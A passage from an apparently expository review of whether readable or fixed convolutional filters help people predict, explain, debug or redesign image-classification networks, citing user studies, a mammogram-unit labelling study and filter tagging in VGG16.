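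People's confidence didn't reliably indicate how well they did. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicking. Features that were active in a small area were easier to locate and describe. This is mildly encouraging for convolutional filters, because each one covers a few neighbouring positions. But none of the six networks was convolutional, and six networks are too few to establish much about what makes features readable.

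Better explanations can also raise the scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test in which 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to say which copy would activate a unit more. They did better with synthetic examples generated by a newer method than with those generated by an older one. But these units were in the output layer, where each unit stands for a class that already has a name.

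### From units to decisions

A person who can predict every unit might still be unable to predict the network's answer because of the number of mixing weights. Tests of whole decisions are therefore more relevant, but they mostly involve post hoc explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used forward simulation with a time-series classifier. Participants practised on 20 examples, then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more using only the explanation. Explanations that were more correct didn't always improve people's predictions. An exact account of the filters could likewise fail to help people predict a network's decisions.

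The closest study with clinicians examined learned filters. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) had radiologists label units in networks that classify mammograms. The radiologists found that some units responded to medically meaningful patterns, such as masses and calcified blood vessels. This doesn't establish that the labels would help a radiologist catch a wrong diagnosis.

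There seems to be no published study in which engineers or clinicians did better with specified filters than with learned ones, so for now the claim that specified filters help users rests on the filters' familiar appearance. A comparison wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could train PFNet18 and a ResNet to the same accuracy, plant the same fault in both, and see which group of engineers finds it sooner. Existing methods for testing people include Kim, Meister and colleagues' *HIVE*, which measures how useful visual explanations are to people who make decisions with help from AI.

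### Explaining, finding faults and redesigning

People want readable filters for different reasons, and the evidence is not equally good for all of them.

The evidence that readable filters make individual decisions explainable comes from very small networks, such as the written medical classifiers. People can explain each of the gaming detector's flags completely because training could change only its patterns and its inputs have names. No one has shown that fixed filters let people predict or explain an individual answer from a deep network with learned mixing.

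An explanation of a decision also doesn't justify it. The gaming detector's explanation is just as exact when the detector wrongly flags a student as when it is right. A teacher who reads that the student asked for a hint and then made two mistakes could decide that the student was honestly struggling, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the filter.

Filters help in finding a fault when it is in the signal processing, like the failure of Narwaria's ReLU network on negative averages. Faults that come from a mismatch between the network and its data, as in Astra's uterus classifiers, are much harder to see in the filters.

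Nguyen and Weller (2021), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, used learned filters to look for faults of the second kind. They tagged each filter in VGG16 with the classes whose images activated it most, then looked at the tags on the filters that were active for two misclassified photographs. One, labelled "mortarboard", showed a graduate in a gown and a mortarboard. The network classified it as "academic gown", and filters with both tags were active. The other showed an old computer from the side, which the network classified as a cash machine with 99% confidence. The most active filters had the tag "cash machine", followed by "screen" and "CD player".

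Nguyen and Weller conclude that the network needs more training photographs of old computers seen from the side. Their conclusion may well be right, but it comes from looking at the photograph and knowing what the other training images look like. The tags mostly repeat that the photograph activated the network the way cash machines do, which was already clear from the network's answer. Nguyen and Weller didn't retrain the network to check their conclusion, and they didn't test the tags on users.

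Nguyen and Weller's results also show that readability can conflict with completeness. For 80% of test images, the correct class was among the 50 most common tags on the active filters, far more than the 5% expected if the tags were random. But to get this result, they had to tag a quarter of the filters in every layer with each of the 1,000 classes, so an average filter had 250 tags. They acknowledge that more tags make a filter harder to interpret.

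The best evidence is for *redesigning the system*, because engineers have made changes and measured the results. For example, Gaudio and colleagues removed most of a network's filters, and other researchers recalculated VOneNet's filters for smaller images. The gaming detector should be even easier to change. If an expert rejects one of its 132 patterns, an engineer can delete it, which will remove only the flags that no other pattern supports.

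Most of these changes depended more on a formula or a rule than on a name for each filter. For instance, GPT-6 Astra resized the filters of the cat and dog classifier although no one had said what they detected. The radiologists could name units in a mammogram network, but an engineer couldn't tell from the names alone which weights to change to make the network detect a different disease.
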